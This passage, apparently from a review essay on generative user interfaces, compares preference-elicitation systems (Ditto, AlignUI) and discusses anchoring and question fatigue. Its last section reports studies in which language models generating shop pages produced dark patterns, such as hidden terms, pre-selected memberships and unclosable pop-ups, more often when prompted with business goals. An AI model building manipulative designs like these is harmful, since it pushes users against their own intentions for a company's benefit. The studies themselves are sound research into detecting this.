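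The profiles were better at predicting feelings than actions. The researchers scored predictions of whether a person would act on a mark, using a measure where lower is better and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. Predictions from people's own histories scored 0.25, 0.16 and 0.26, almost the same as predictions based on all the participants together. Personal history helped more in predicting whether someone would be glad or annoyed to see a mark.

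The two studies of Ditto show that people can use questions like these and often like them. Neither study compared Ditto with a system that asks nothing, or measured whether the final page helped people do the task better, so it is still unknown whether the questions improve results.

### Using other people's preferences

A model could skip some of these questions if it had data on what similar users prefer. *ALIGNUI* (Liu, Sra and Xiao, 2026) collected 720 preferences from 50 people about controls for editing images. It gathered 30 answers for each combination of eight tasks and three qualities: predictability, efficiency and explorability (how easily a control lets someone try different possibilities).

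In a preliminary study, ten people adjusted an image's brightness with different controls, and their preferences depended heavily on the quality they were judging. Seven found preset buttons the most predictable, but nine chose a slider for exploring. Without any preference data, GPT-4o suggested a box with up and down arrows for predictability.

AlignUI gives the model these records when it generates an interface. The user describes a task and what they care about, such as speed. The model looks for similar tasks among the eight, finds the controls that people preferred for that quality, and writes the code for them. The model needs no further training, so a designer could add new preferences at any time.

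The researchers tested AlignUI on six new tasks, including aligning text and placing a logo. Participants preferred the controls it chose with the data to those it chose without the data on all three qualities, and using the full set of 30 answers worked better than using a sample of ten. The paper's abstract and conclusion say there were 72 participants, but its introduction and study description say 78. The breakdown by gender adds up to 78, but 72 would fill the study's 36 task orders exactly twice, so the researchers may have recruited 78 people and used the answers of 72.

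A more serious weakness of the test is that participants saw the model's reasons beside each set of controls, and with AlignUI those reasons could draw on what earlier users had written. Some people may have chosen a set because its explanation was more persuasive. The study also covers only the type of control, not the layout or content of a page.

Ditto asks the user what they want, whereas AlignUI relies on what other people liked. AlignUI's approach saves effort, but the user may not want what most people prefer, and sometimes there is no majority preference to follow. When the task was to match a colour exactly, people were evenly split over which of four controls was the most predictable. The two methods could be combined by generating a first version from other people's preferences and then asking the user questions to correct it.

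### Tiring questions and leading options

Each question takes some effort to answer. Li and colleagues found that answering a model's questions was no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding. But their participants had agreed to spend five minutes on it, and the cook, who wants to start dinner, may be less willing to answer questions.

In Ditto, people acted on 24% of marks the first time they saw them and on 13–15% of marks that reappeared after being passed over. Part of this drop would occur even without fatigue, because the marks that return are the ones people cared less about. Participants' comments suggest that the relevance of the questions matters more than their number. One wanted "better questions, not more questions", and another found some questions too obvious.

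The options can also influence the answer. When participants expressed a preference through one of Ditto's marks, they chose an alternative the system had offered 79% of the time. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* explains that information shown beside a question can affect the preferences people form while answering. They may rely too heavily on the first figure they see, so a suggested budget of $40 could move the cook's answer closer to $40.

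One Ditto user said that without the alternatives, "I would probably have been satisfied and just used it". That could mean the marks revealed something he wanted, or that they made him dissatisfied with a page that was good enough. Asking later whether the change had been worth making would help to distinguish the two.

Li and colleagues tested whether talking to the model influenced people's answers and found no such effect. People who had talked to it answered "yes" to about the same share of test questions as people who had only written a paragraph. The result is somewhat reassuring, but it compares group averages, which could stay the same if the conversation moved individuals in opposite directions. People also probably have firmer views about stealing bread than about whether comments belong in a list or on a board, so their layout choices may be easier to sway.

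### Layout preferences and values

If the cook picks a calendar over a list, her choice shows how she likes to see a week of meals, but not that she objects to killing animals. A value should apply to many different decisions, whereas layout preferences in Ditto didn't carry over well even from one page to the next. One participant chose a weekly calendar for one page and a list of badges for another, though the whole study had only six pairs of choices similar enough to compare.

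The distinction isn't absolute. When the researcher groups her co-authors' comments by significance, she is also deciding whose criticism counts most. A system that stored only "prefers boards" would not record that decision.

Questions in words can get closer to users' values. In the conversations about stolen bread, some participants explained that feeding a starving child justified the theft, a reason the model could apply to a new case. Sliders that set how much caring or achievement appears in a feed also address values directly. A generative interface could ask the cook whether she avoids any foods and why. Her answer would help with shopping and restaurants as well as dinner. It would also be more sensitive than a preference for calendars, and Li and colleagues warn that even a little information about someone can reveal other personal characteristics.

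### Manipulative design in generated pages

A model that learned to build pages from existing websites may also have learned their dark patterns, which are features that push people to act against their own intentions in ways that benefit a company. In *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four models generate 312 parts of online shops, such as search bars and checkout forms. Trained designers found at least one dark pattern in 37% of them. The rate was 92% for newsletter sign-ups and zero for search bars.

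The most common problem was missing information, such as a "limited offer" with no end date. Other examples were pop-ups without a close button and an expensive membership selected by default. The designers' broad definition also covered a discount for joining a newsletter and a brightly coloured "Add to Cart" button. Many shoppers would consider these ordinary sales techniques, so the models probably produced something most people would call a trick less than 37% of the time.

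*Deception at Scale*, a later paper by Chen and colleagues, extended the study to 1,080 components. The rate was 52.5% with neutral instructions and 68.3% when the instructions mentioned business goals such as larger orders. Asking for a user-friendly design lowered it to 46.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The rates are higher than in the first study, but the models and the definition both changed, so the increase doesn't show that models were getting worse.

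An earlier experiment, reported in heise online's *Generated online stores*, found a much larger effect of business goals. Participants had AI build online shoe shops. A plain brief led to eight manipulative designs in total. When the brief also included the goals of promoting the company's own shoe and gaining newsletter subscribers, there were 103.

Chen and colleagues then tried stronger instructions on a smaller set of components. The table shows how many of the 36 components from each model had a deceptive design.

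| Instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 17 | 54% |
| Make it user-friendly | 19 | 22 | 57% |
| Avoid deceptive design | 17 | 18 | 49% |
| Follow six rules that define deception | 16 | 17 | 46% |
| Follow 12 rules based on human values | 11 | 17 | 39% |

The rules based on values such as informed consent, privacy and autonomy had the lowest rate. A model given informed consent as a rule replaced a "Buy Now" button with "View Details". But the overall difference between the instructions wasn't statistically significant, and the improvement over neutral instructions came entirely from Gemini, as the rules made no difference with DeepSeek.

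These were parts of shops, and nobody has shown that pages built for a user's own request have the same problem. The sample of Google's instructions covers design and accuracy, not sales. But a company could add a business goal to its instructions in one line that users never see. The effects would also be harder to catch, because an inspector can examine a shop's single checkout page but not every page that a model builds for a single request.

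The questions themselves could become manipulative too. Two of the six axes, saliency and assertiveness, describe methods that dark patterns also use, such as making one option stand out or blocking the page until the user responds. If a company tuned its questions to maximise responses, it would probably choose the ones that interrupt people, since Ditto's users acted on those most often.
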